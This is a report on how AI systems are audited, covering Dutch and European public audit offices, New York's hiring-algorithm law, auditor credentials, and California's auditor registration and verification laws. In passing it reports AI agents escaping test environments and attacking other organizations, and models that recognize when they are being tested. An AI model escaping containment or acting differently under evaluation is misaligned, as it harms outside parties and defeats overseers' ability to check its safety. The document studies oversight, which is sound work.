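For its 2021 report, the Court asked ministries to list algorithms that predict or recommend something and have a substantial effect on government decisions. They submitted 86, of which at most 10% were technically sophisticated. Almost no ministry had a complete list of its own algorithms. The Court then tried the framework on a decision tree for checking applications, a system for spotting unusual objects, and a facial recognition system that controlled entry to a site. Two of the three owners could not prove that they had the relevant IT risks under control, partly because outside companies managed the algorithms and officials had assumed these companies had proper controls.

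In 2022 the Court applied the framework to nine algorithms in use at nine organizations. It chose algorithms that affected many people or seemed likely to go wrong, from a range of technologies and areas of government. An algorithm passed only if the organization using it had taken measures against the risks on every important element of the framework. Three passed and six failed, according to the full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), by the Algemene Rekenkamer (the Court's Dutch name).

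| What the algorithm does | Type | Result | Main reasons for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Decision tree | Passed | |
| Matches traffic fines to addresses | Data exchange | Passed | |
| Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Data exchange | Passed | |
| Assesses applications for coronavirus business aid | Risk model | Failed | Weak IT controls |
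| Assesses applications for housing benefit | Decision tree | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Assesses applications for state pensions | Decision tree | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Searches for foreign nationals who are already registered | Search function | Failed | Unclear responsibilities after outsourcing; no proof of adequate IT controls |
| Checks the quality of passport photographs | Image recognition | Failed | No control over an outsourced system; no privacy assessment |
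| Predicts where and when crime is likely | Learning algorithm | Failed | No check for bias; no privacy assessment; more data than necessary |

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, and both complex ones failed. Nine algorithms are too few to prove much, but the pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the framework on a far more complex AI model.

The passport photograph case shows how auditors apply the framework. An agency that outsources an algorithm may no longer know what the algorithm does, so auditors examine what the agency agreed with its supplier and how it monitors the result. The National Office for Identity Data's contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The agency did not know which features of a photograph the software considered, and it could not check whether the software still worked properly. The Court found that the algorithm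 had become a black box for the agency, which created a risk that the software would reject photographs of people of some nationalities more often. The Court recommended that the government include clear agreements about algorithms in its contracts and monitor them continuously.

The Court had found a serious gap but did not know whether the software discriminated. An auditor could test this without seeing the code by submitting a large, representative set of acceptable photographs from different groups and comparing the rejection rates. The test would need technical staff and the supplier's cooperation. In most of the nine cases, the organizations did not check for bias or its effects, and the Court concluded only that it could not rule bias out.

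Relying on officials for information can mislead even a well-protected auditor. In 2021, the Court worked from the ministries' own lists and reported that automated decisions were confined to simple administrative tasks with no effect on private citizens. A year later it examined four algorithms that could approve applications without an official, including applications for housing benefit and state pensions. Different definitions may explain some of the discrepancy, and the coronavirus scheme was new, but the ministries' lists had given the Court too reassuring a picture.

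The Dutch minister responsible for digital affairs responded quickly to the audit by asking departments to have their own IT and privacy officers judge whether they could safely keep using the six algorithms. The officers said yes, and she accepted their judgment while the organizations worked on the problems. Several organizations disputed the findings, and the Court found the replies from the police and the migration department worrying. The Court could only publish its objections, promise to follow up, and suggest that the responsible minister intervene.

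Parliament later asked the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) what share of government algorithms fell short. The Court replied that it couldn't estimate this because no central list existed. The 2022 result couldn't serve as an estimate either, because the Court had deliberately chosen risky cases. In October 2024 it reported that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems. According to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), the government had not properly assessed the dangers of about half of them, and only 5% were in the official register. The Court had moved from testing a few systems in depth to a broad survey, which better shows the extent of the problem but gives less evidence about whether any one system works.

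### The parallel audit of twelve countries

Twelve European audit offices took the broad approach much further between May 2024 and December 2025. Israel's office led the project, which also included the offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. EUROSAI, the European association of supreme audit institutions, reported the results in *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026).

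The offices voted to examine nine topics, including budgets, security, government projects and staff. They then wrote 92 questions so that they could compare countries with different laws and terminology. Some questions had yes-or-no answers, some had numerical answers, and others had longer answers that the coordinators sorted into common categories. Some offices could not get answers to every question, even with a legal mandate.

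Every country reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. EUROSAI found that governments often treated ethics as a matter of principle, without providing consistent, testable assurance. Fewer than half of the countries had a clearly defined AI budget. When governments measured the results of AI projects, they tended to focus more on efficiency than on the model's performance or risks.

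All twelve countries relied on outside companies for cloud computing, and most depended at least partly on outside suppliers for language technology for their own languages. Problems like the one with the Dutch passport photographs could therefore arise almost anywhere in Europe.

Every country also reported a shortage of AI experts in government as a whole. Audit offices recruit from the same group of people, so they probably have the same difficulty. None of the nine topics covered the auditors' own skills. EUROSAI's president wrote in the foreword that audit offices must have the skills, methods and tools to audit AI with confidence, but this doesn't show that they have them.

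The project included some training at ten meetings, where participants heard from outside experts, tried AI tools for auditors, and learned from a Norwegian colleague about an audit of AI in Norway's central government. Nobody reported testing what participants had learned. By publication, six of the offices had contributed reports of their own, one planned to publish later in 2026, and five had not confirmed that they would publish.

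Audit methods are also still developing. Five years after the white paper, Brand and Hoffmann (2025) propose an audit framework for these offices in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*. Brand is a legal consultant and Hoffmann is a computer scientist who runs a company, roughly the mix of skills such audits require. A new framework will not help an office much without staff who can run the tests.

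### New York's hiring algorithms

None of these audits shows how well an audit office can check someone else's review of safety documents. The closest evidence comes from the Office of the New York State Comptroller, which is not a supreme audit institution but does similar work for one state. It re-examined documents that a city agency had already reviewed.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers who use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use it.

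The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Calculating the ratio is easy, but a reviewer also has to judge whether the data were suitable, whether the auditor was independent, and whether the employer left out a group.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had published the required information.

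If all 17 potential violations were real and included the one the city had found, the city caught about 6% of them. Nobody has fully investigated them, and the Comptroller's staff could have raised false alarms or missed other problems. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain as a difference of opinion.

Access doesn't seem to explain it, since both offices reviewed audits that the companies had published. The city agency had a formal workbook for investigating violations but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's own technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law. An organization can therefore have the necessary expertise available and still do an incompetent review. If an AI regulator says it has access to technical experts, auditors should ask how often its reviewers consult them.

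The Comptroller's staff called the city's public hotline with made-up complaints about hiring software, a simple method that many AI evaluators might not think of. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the right department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city had received very few complaints, which without the test calls could easily have looked like a sign that employers were complying.

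The city agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, agreeing to consult the technology office and improve its reviews of bias audits. But it declined to look into why it received so few complaints, to search for unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

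Experience may have helped the Comptroller's office. It had audited the city's use of AI in 2023, and in 2025 it published an audit of four state agencies, including the prison and motor vehicle departments. The office found that protections had not kept up with the state's use of AI, Government Technology reported. When the Comptroller followed up on the 2023 audit in August 2026, the city had only partly carried out the recommendations and still relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools.

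### How far AI safety auditing could copy them

Supreme audit institutions are a good model for some of what AI safety auditing lacks. Their staff can usually demand records from the bodies they audit, and those bodies can't switch to a more agreeable auditor. The auditors also usually have more control over what they publish than METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI. The Dutch Court published its criteria a year before its main audit and printed the minister's reply with its own response, so readers could see what the auditors had looked for and where the government disagreed.

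This procedure works best when the system has a definite job, which a general-purpose model lacks. An auditor can compare a pension algorithm's decisions with those that pension law requires, but has no similar set of correct answers for checking a claim that a general-purpose model is safe. The test for reused data is also much harder to apply. An agency can list the benefit applications it used for training, but a developer that trained its model on a large part of the internet may struggle to show that the training data did not include the test questions.

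No supreme audit institution appears to have tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The Dutch Court said in 2021 that algorithms were not a black box to its auditors, but at least nine in ten of the algorithms on its list were simple or of medium complexity. The National Audit Office wrote that, around the time of the white paper, it did not come across many machine-learning models in public decision-making. Auditors with so few cases to practise on could not have learned much about eliciting a model's capabilities or about models that recognize when they are being tested.

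Audit offices also tend to be slow. The twelve-country audit took about 20 months from its first meeting to the end of 2025, and publication took another three months. Anthropic revises its safety framework so often that, at that pace, an audit office would probably publish conclusions about rules and models the company had already replaced.

An audit office could reasonably begin with its own country's AI institute. It already has the legal right to audit the institute, and its staff know how to check whether an institute tested what it said it tested and followed up on the flaws it found. The office could also repeat a sample of the institute's reviews, as auditors did in New York. It would have to hire specialists for the technical work, and would need at least a few machine-learning staff of its own to choose those specialists well.

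## Certification, accreditation and licensing of auditors

An audit office hiring a specialist in AI testing has to judge the specialist's skill before seeing any of their work, and readers of an audit report are in much the same position. In older professions, both can look for a license or certificate. Professional bodies and governments are now creating equivalents for AI auditors, but these vary widely in how much checking they require.

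### Four kinds of recognition

A professional body certifies a person, usually after an examination. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, recognizes an organization as competent to issue certificates or run tests. A public agency registers a business by putting it on a list. A licensing authority gives a practitioner legal permission to work, as the California Board of Accountancy does for accountants.

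| Kind of recognition | Who checks | What they check | What they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying a person | A professional body | Examination results, often experience | The credential, though the person can usually keep working |
| Accrediting a body | An accreditation body | Staff, procedures and a sample of the work | The accreditation, though the body may still sell certificates to buyers who accept them |
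| Registering a business | A public agency | The information on the form, and sometimes more | The place on the list |
| Licensing a practitioner | A public authority | Usually education, examinations, experience and conduct | The right to practice |

California will soon forbid unregistered businesses to do certain AI audits. Although the scheme is called registration, it will work much like licensing, because an auditor removed from the register will lose the right to do those audits. But nobody will have examined the auditor's skill before registration. A voluntary credential with a hard examination would be better evidence of competence, even though anyone could practice without it.

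### The certificate chain for AI management systems

The most developed system for recognizing auditors covers audits of how companies manage AI. A certification body audits the developer against ISO/IEC 42001 (2023). An accreditation body checks the certification body against ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, and an older general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Accreditation bodies also review one another, so that buyers in one country have some reason to trust a certificate issued in another.

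ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. The developer compares its safeguards with a reference list of controls and justifies any it leaves out. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. The certification body first checks whether the developer is ready for a full audit, then interviews staff and examines records to see whether they follow the developer's procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

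Under the general standard, a certification body must define what its people need to know to review applications and choose audit teams, to carry out audits, and to decide whether to grant certificates. The people who decide can't have done the audit. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for the AI knowledge these jobs need. Broadly, auditors need to understand AI technology and its risks, the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, and the client's business. The team can bring in a technical expert, who works under an auditor's direction. The certification body must check its auditors' competence before relying on them and monitor it afterwards, partly by watching them work. The accreditation body examines the certification body's files and observes some of its audits.

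The person who reviews the application influences the audit by choosing the audit team. A reviewer who can't distinguish a company that trains advanced models from one that only adds a chatbot to its website may choose otherwise good auditors who can't follow the client's work.

These are sensible requirements for judging a management system, but the certificate does not show that a model is safe, or even that anyone outside the company has tested it. If a developer claims that its model falls below a threshold for biological risk, a certifier could confirm that the company has a procedure for assessing the risk and that the responsible employee approved the result. The certifier would not have to decide whether the tests measured the danger or brought out the model's full ability. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and chooses which parts of its business the certificate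 covers, so it can leave out a riskier internal model.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and it later missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. The standard does not require a certifier to attack a client's classifiers, so the missed gap doesn't mean that the certifier made a mistake. Accreditation doesn't add such testing either, because an accreditation body checks whether the certifier did its job well, and that job does not include testing the model.

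### Credentials for individual auditors

ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure information systems, launched a credential called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognized audit qualification, such as ISACA's own certificate for information systems auditors or a license as a certified public accountant. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions. About a third of it covers governance and risk, nearly half covers how organizations develop and run AI systems, and the rest covers audit tools and techniques.

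An accountant who passes the exam has shown a grasp of AI's vocabulary, risks and usual controls. But multiple-choice questions can't test whether someone reading a hundred transcripts would notice that a developer had barely tried to get a good score. The entry rule also oddly excludes an evaluator who has spent five years testing advanced models but has no audit qualification, even though it admits accountants who have never tested one.

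ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, lets anyone take its online courses for free and then sit examinations to become a ForHumanity Certified Auditor. The training centres on ForHumanity's own criteria, including sets written for particular laws, such as EU data protection law. Passing is evidence that someone can apply those criteria, but much weaker evidence that they can recognize when the criteria are inadequate.

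Practitioners founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors in 2023. It is more of a professional association than an examining body, and it aims to agree on training and conduct for people who audit algorithms. Membership shows a commitment to the profession but is not a test of skill.

Even an imperfect examination could help clients who can't judge an auditor's skill directly. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people want to audit AI systems and 20 of them are competent. If 90% of the competent candidates and 30% of the others pass, 42 people get the credential and 18 of them are competent. A client's chance of picking a competent auditor rises from 20% to about 43%. But most credential holders still can't do the job, and two people who can do it have failed. Clients could therefore end up worse off if they took the credential as proof of competence and stopped making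 their own checks.

### European and British tests of qualification

EU law applies its strictest test to organizations. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body is an organization that a national authority has designated to assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. Article 31 requires it to be independent of the companies it assesses and to have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI and data. It may use outside specialists but must have enough expertise of its own to evaluate their work. The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation if the body no longer qualifies.

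The requirements for notified bodies hardly apply to the safety documentation of frontier developers. These bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. Providers of most other high-risk systems assess their own systems, and general-purpose models come under separate rules.

For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice calls for "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators. They need significant expertise in the risk they are assessing, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. Of all the European tests, this comes closest to what is needed to check the biology claim, because it requires knowledge of both the subject and the testing. But there is no official list of qualified evaluators, so the developer is the first to decide whether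 its evaluator qualifies. A developer can also go without an external evaluator if its model is similar to another that is known to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception is realistic because few such evaluators exist, but it can leave a model without outside evaluation.

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the UK government considered certifying or registering professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It preferred to start with the professionals because the standards for judging methods and firms were still immature. The government promised to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Starting with the framework is reasonable, since any sensible examination would have to follow it. The government also promised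 £11 million for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026. But these steps are preparatory, and none of them gives the government power to stop an incompetent auditor from working.

### Registration in California

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that make the state the first in the US to regulate who may audit AI, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, argued that the public can't expect the industry to evaluate itself, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

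Under the enacted text of a California law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. This probably includes checking whether a developer followed the safety framework that California requires it to publish, but not testing how well a model answers virology questions, unless the test is part of such a check. The law therefore covers the work that generalist auditors do best, but may not cover much of what evaluators such as SecureBio do.

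To register, an auditor has to file:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure that cites the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

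AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience. An auditor can apparently register without any certifications, and it doesn't have to justify the accuracy of its methods if it makes no claims about it. The agency must publish what auditors file, next to a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement. An expert reading an auditor's operating procedure might notice, for instance, that the auditor never looks at raw test results. But auditors can redact trade secrets, which may make such an omission hard to spot.

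Once an audit begins, AB 1405 does require the people working on it to collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, including specialist expertise where the subject calls for it. The agency can also adopt further professional standards on competence, so it could probably introduce a practical test without another law.

Enforcement depends heavily on complaints. The agency may investigate a reported violation and can remove the auditor from the register after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. But a developer that paid for an undemanding audit has little reason to report it. The audit report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it, so outsiders may never see it. The auditor's own employees are the most likely source of complaints about incompetence, and the law protects them from retaliation. New York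 City's agency also relied mainly on complaints to enforce the city's hiring law, and it missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found.

The audit report should at least inform the developer. It must state which matters within its scope the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. For example, a registered auditor that received only a summary of the biology tests would have to disclose that.

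Licensed accountants must register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its independence and competence requirements if they follow their profession's rules, which also demand competence. The Board of Accountancy investigates any violations the agency finds. However, the Board's expertise is in accounting, and Homewood and colleagues rated the largest accounting firms low on AI expertise. If one of these firms accepted a badly designed biology test, the Board might have as much trouble as the firm in seeing the flaw.

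AB 1405 doesn't require any developer to commission an audit, but other laws may create demand for audits. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, another law that Newsom signed in September, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits for operators of companion chatbots. Auditors could gain a lot of experience from that work, but little of it would help them judge a claim about biological weapons.

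### Independent verification organizations

The other September law creates a higher, voluntary tier. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. An applicant must set out its qualifications, describe the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and supply documents that let the agency verify its application.

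SB 813 leaves most of the detail to the agency. When writing its criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff or contractors with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Developers can pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

Assessors' competence will depend heavily on what the agency accepts as sufficient expertise. It could accept a list of doctorates, or it could ask applicants to find the errors in the records of a real evaluation. To use the harder test, the agency would need people who already know the answers. SB 813 requires it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups should provide technical knowledge, but some of the advice on choosing assessors will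 come from companies that those assessors may later assess.

The agency also has to write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take account of conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's competence into question, as well as conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor documentation, departures from appropriate standards and lapses in cybersecurity. But an IVO's annual report has to cover only its methods, changes in its governance and funding, and changes to its application. The IVO need not list the flaws it found, or the flaws it missed that someone else discovered. The agency would have to get evidence of incompetence from other sources, such as inspections of the IVO's work.

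SB 813 changed so much in the legislature that many older descriptions of it are now wrong. In an early version, California's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given a developer a defense against lawsuits over injury or damage. Legislators later weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the different design the bill had by the summer of 2026. A seven-member commission would have written minimum and advanced safety standards, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have had to be able to verify that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there.

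The enacted law has neither the commission nor its two sets of standards. It doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, and an audit is now only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. California could therefore recognize an IVO as good at measuring risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable. Two competent IVOs could get the same measurements and reach different conclusions about whether a model was safe enough.

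### The executive order and the November report

Newsom acted again on September 18, issuing Executive Order N-9-26 after several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he was now seeking some of the measures in a tougher bill he had vetoed two years before. The order moved the deadline for the IVO criteria up from January 2028 to May 1, 2027. It also moved the opening of the auditor register up to 2027, though the summary on Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 as the date.

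The order also asked for recommendations on giving IVOs much more to do. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), they might work on site at frontier companies, approve the standards for verifying developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and keep checking that a developer could shut its models down in an emergency. These jobs require different skills. Someone who can find the weak step in a risk assessment may not know how to confirm that every running copy of a model has stopped. A separate designation for each job would be more useful than a single title for organizations that can do any of them, because readers could see which jobs an organization was qualified to do.

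Random Lengths News also reported a proposal to have independent third parties write frontier companies' safety plans. An organization that wrote a plan and then verified it would be checking its own work, which AB 1405 forbids registered auditors to do. Because so few organizations are competent, having some of them write plans would also leave fewer to do the audits.

The Government Operations Agency published the recommendations on November 18 in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who had helped develop the idea of licensed private regulators for AI. The report proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading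 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would supply the two things missing from SB 813, a duty to undergo outside checks and an official standard to check against.

The report also recommends that California license IVOs and revoke the license of any that fails to maintain enough independence or technical expertise, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Making lost expertise a ground for revocation is a good idea, because an AI auditor can become incompetent without doing anything wrong. If its three best evaluators leave for a developer, it may keep its reputation and clean record but lose most of its ability to find flaws. The state would notice only if it tracked the auditor's staff and reviewed their work.

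Another recommendation is that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies hire them. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR described the "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. State assignment would relieve some of that pressure. It could also improve competence if officials matched each claim to a team with the right skills, but officials who couldn't judge those skills might send the work to whoever was free.

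The report also proposes funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, but if small evaluators were allowed to use CalCompute, they would depend less on free computing credits from the companies they investigate.

Starting December 7, 2026, legislators can introduce bills based on the report. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The prospects for licensing are less clear, and licensing would only screen existing auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, argues that the state will need to strengthen the wider group of organizations that evaluate and assess AI. That requires training, computing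 power and access to models, which a licensing test does not provide.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not created a license for AI auditors. The VET AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have come closest to preparing one. It would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary specifications for AI assurance, and would have set up a committee to recommend criteria for certifying the people and organizations that provide it. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended.

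Part of the industry now wants mandatory audits by qualified professionals. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared advanced models to aircraft, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. He called for "a qualified third party" to test the largest models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under a framework that Anthropic published with his essay, evaluators would see unredacted risk reports, have access to the most capable models, and publish their disagreements with the developer. Evaluators would need to be competent to use those rights well. An incompetent one might produce a confident endorsement, so much would depend on who decided which evaluators were qualified and how.

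Other companies are more reluctant. Technology trade associations opposed SB 813. The Business Software Alliance raised concerns about an early version of AB 1405, saying the auditing industry was still developing and audits were costly, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. Mondaq reported that the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington in late September 2026 and endorsed an approach that favors self-regulation. Federal licensing of auditors therefore looks unlikely soon.

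### The dispute over a market of auditors

Fathom, the nonprofit headed by Andrew Freedman, sponsored SB 813. In the system Fathom favors, the government sets the outcomes AI developers must achieve and licenses private independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check whether developers achieve them. Developers opt in by choosing a licensed IVO and in return get some protection from lawsuits. An IVO that lets unsafe systems through can lose its license.

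The argument for this is largely about competence. Private organizations can hire specialists a government would struggle to recruit, and can replace an obsolete test without waiting for new regulations. If IVOs compete, each has a reason to find better ways of measuring safety. Freedman also hopes that separating technical findings from political decisions would "insulate the facts".

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, doubts that independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be insulated from politics. He points out that vaccines are safe, yet the facts about them have become political. He also doubts the benefits of competition among IVOs. He expects them to compete mainly on speed and price, because the developers who choose and pay them want as little oversight as possible.

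Scholl mainly compares IVOs with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid agencies to rate them. If an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The government recognized the agencies, as it would IVOs, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the firms' survival. A strict agency would have lost business immediately. Scholl also notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

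Customers won't necessarily correct this. People who buy a building want strict fire rules because they don't want it to burn down. But some companies that buy AI may be happy with a lenient auditor, since much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Price competition can reduce competence even if every auditor is honest. Suppose one IVO assigns four specialists to a model for twenty days, another assigns one generalist for four days, and both issue the same certificate. The second audit costs much less and gives the developer the same legal benefit. The first IVO must cut its team or lose the client, unless the people who rely on the certificate can tell the difference.

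Revoking the licenses of careless IVOs, which is Fathom's natural reply, works better for common failures than for rare ones. Suppose careless audits leave a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and careful audits a 0.1% chance. After ten years, a careless IVO would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for a careful one. These figures are invented, but if they were roughly right, the state could learn almost nothing about competence by waiting for disasters. Investors could eventually check rating agencies' work against a steady supply of loan defaults, but a state that licensed IVOs would have to examine their work directly.

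Random assignment of auditors, which reformers discussed for credit ratings, would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl accepts this but argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation, since an IVO would get the same share of the work however good it was. That is true of a pure lottery, but a state could instead assign more work to the IVOs that had done best in checks of their audits, so that they competed to satisfy the state rather than the developer. California's idea of having officials assign evaluations would allow this. Assigning work this way would require a reliable measure of how well auditors perform, which nobody yet has.

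Some of Scholl's criticism applies less to the law California passed than to the original proposal. SB 813 gives developers no firm protection from lawsuits, so they benefit less from an easily obtained certificate, but they also have less reason to hire an IVO at all. If the legislature makes audits compulsory, as the November report recommends, developers will have a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor, and Scholl's objection will matter more.

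### Outdated methods and capable newcomers

Licensing could also keep auditors using methods that no longer work. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards where appropriate ones exist, but in AI evaluation a method may be obsolete by the time it is widely recognized. An auditor may find that the latest models recognize a standard test, and then have to choose between the accepted method and a better one that no standards body has recognized. Some will choose the accepted method because it is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

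California's laws allow for this to some extent. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow only standards appropriate to the system they are auditing, and SB 813 requires the agency to review its IVO criteria regularly. A careful auditor could run the standard test, add the better one, and explain the difference in the report. But the agency would have to revise its criteria quickly, and it will have no advantage over auditors in keeping up with the models.

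Entry requirements could exclude capable newcomers. Many of the people who now do the best evaluations learned on the job and would have had no credential when they started. A rule requiring five years of audit experience, or a qualification like ISACA's, would have kept most of them out. Fees could also be a barrier. The Government Operations Agency estimated that running an early version of the AB 1405 register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole estimate, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a nonprofit with ten staff might have to give up an evaluator to pay it.

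Defenders of licensing can reply that an open market also shuts out capable newcomers. If clients can't judge skill, they will probably hire the firm with the best-known name, and a small team of excellent evaluators can't prove that it is better. A license would help that team if anyone could earn one by passing a practical test, whatever their previous qualifications. The state could scale fees to an auditor's income, limit a new IVO at first to the subjects it had passed, and make licenses expire after a year or two so that established auditors had to show they could still find flaws in the latest models.

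## Auditing without a public mandate

A practical test could show that an auditor knows how to find flaws in the latest models, but the auditor would still need access to a developer. Unlike public audit offices, METR, Apollo Research and the other private evaluators of advanced AI have no public mandate. They work inside a company on terms the company accepts. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced their terms in October and November 2026.

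### What a mandate can supply

A law can require developers to undergo audits, give auditors a right to information and the freedom to publish, protect people who talk to auditors, and provide steady funding. Auditors who lack these supports find it harder to do a good audit and to acquire the skills for future ones.

When no public mandate requires an audit, the developer decides whether one happens and what it covers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as pilots without formal arrangements or commitments on access. A commenter from SecureBio on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* wanted the US government to require companies to let organizations like SecureBio test models before release, because the decision was otherwise up to each company.

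Evaluators mostly learn on the job, so what a developer lets them study also shapes their skills. According to the blog thezvi, METR asked to analyze OpenAI's internal incidents, using the Hugging Face attack as its example. OpenAI instead agreed to a study of misbehavior in its largest training run. METR's staff should learn a lot about training runs from this study, but it won't give them more practice at reconstructing incidents.

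Auditors with no right to information can rely only on what a developer shows them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, for example, all its non-public evidence came from Anthropic. A skilled reviewer can check whether such evidence is consistent, but will have trouble noticing what is missing from a selection of incidents if they have never seen a full incident log.

Interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But without legal protection, even an excellent interviewer may learn only what is already in the documents.

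Publishing an audit lets other auditors learn from it and criticize it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) recorded terms under which evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and the company wrote its own summary of their findings. If only the client reads the full report, nobody else can point out that the auditor used a weak test.

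An evaluator funded by one short engagement at a time can't easily hire a specialist who will take months to recruit and train. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. It and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, or at least forty times what METR was seeking for one of its workstreams. That could train many evaluators, but most of them would depend on a developer's budget for their careers.

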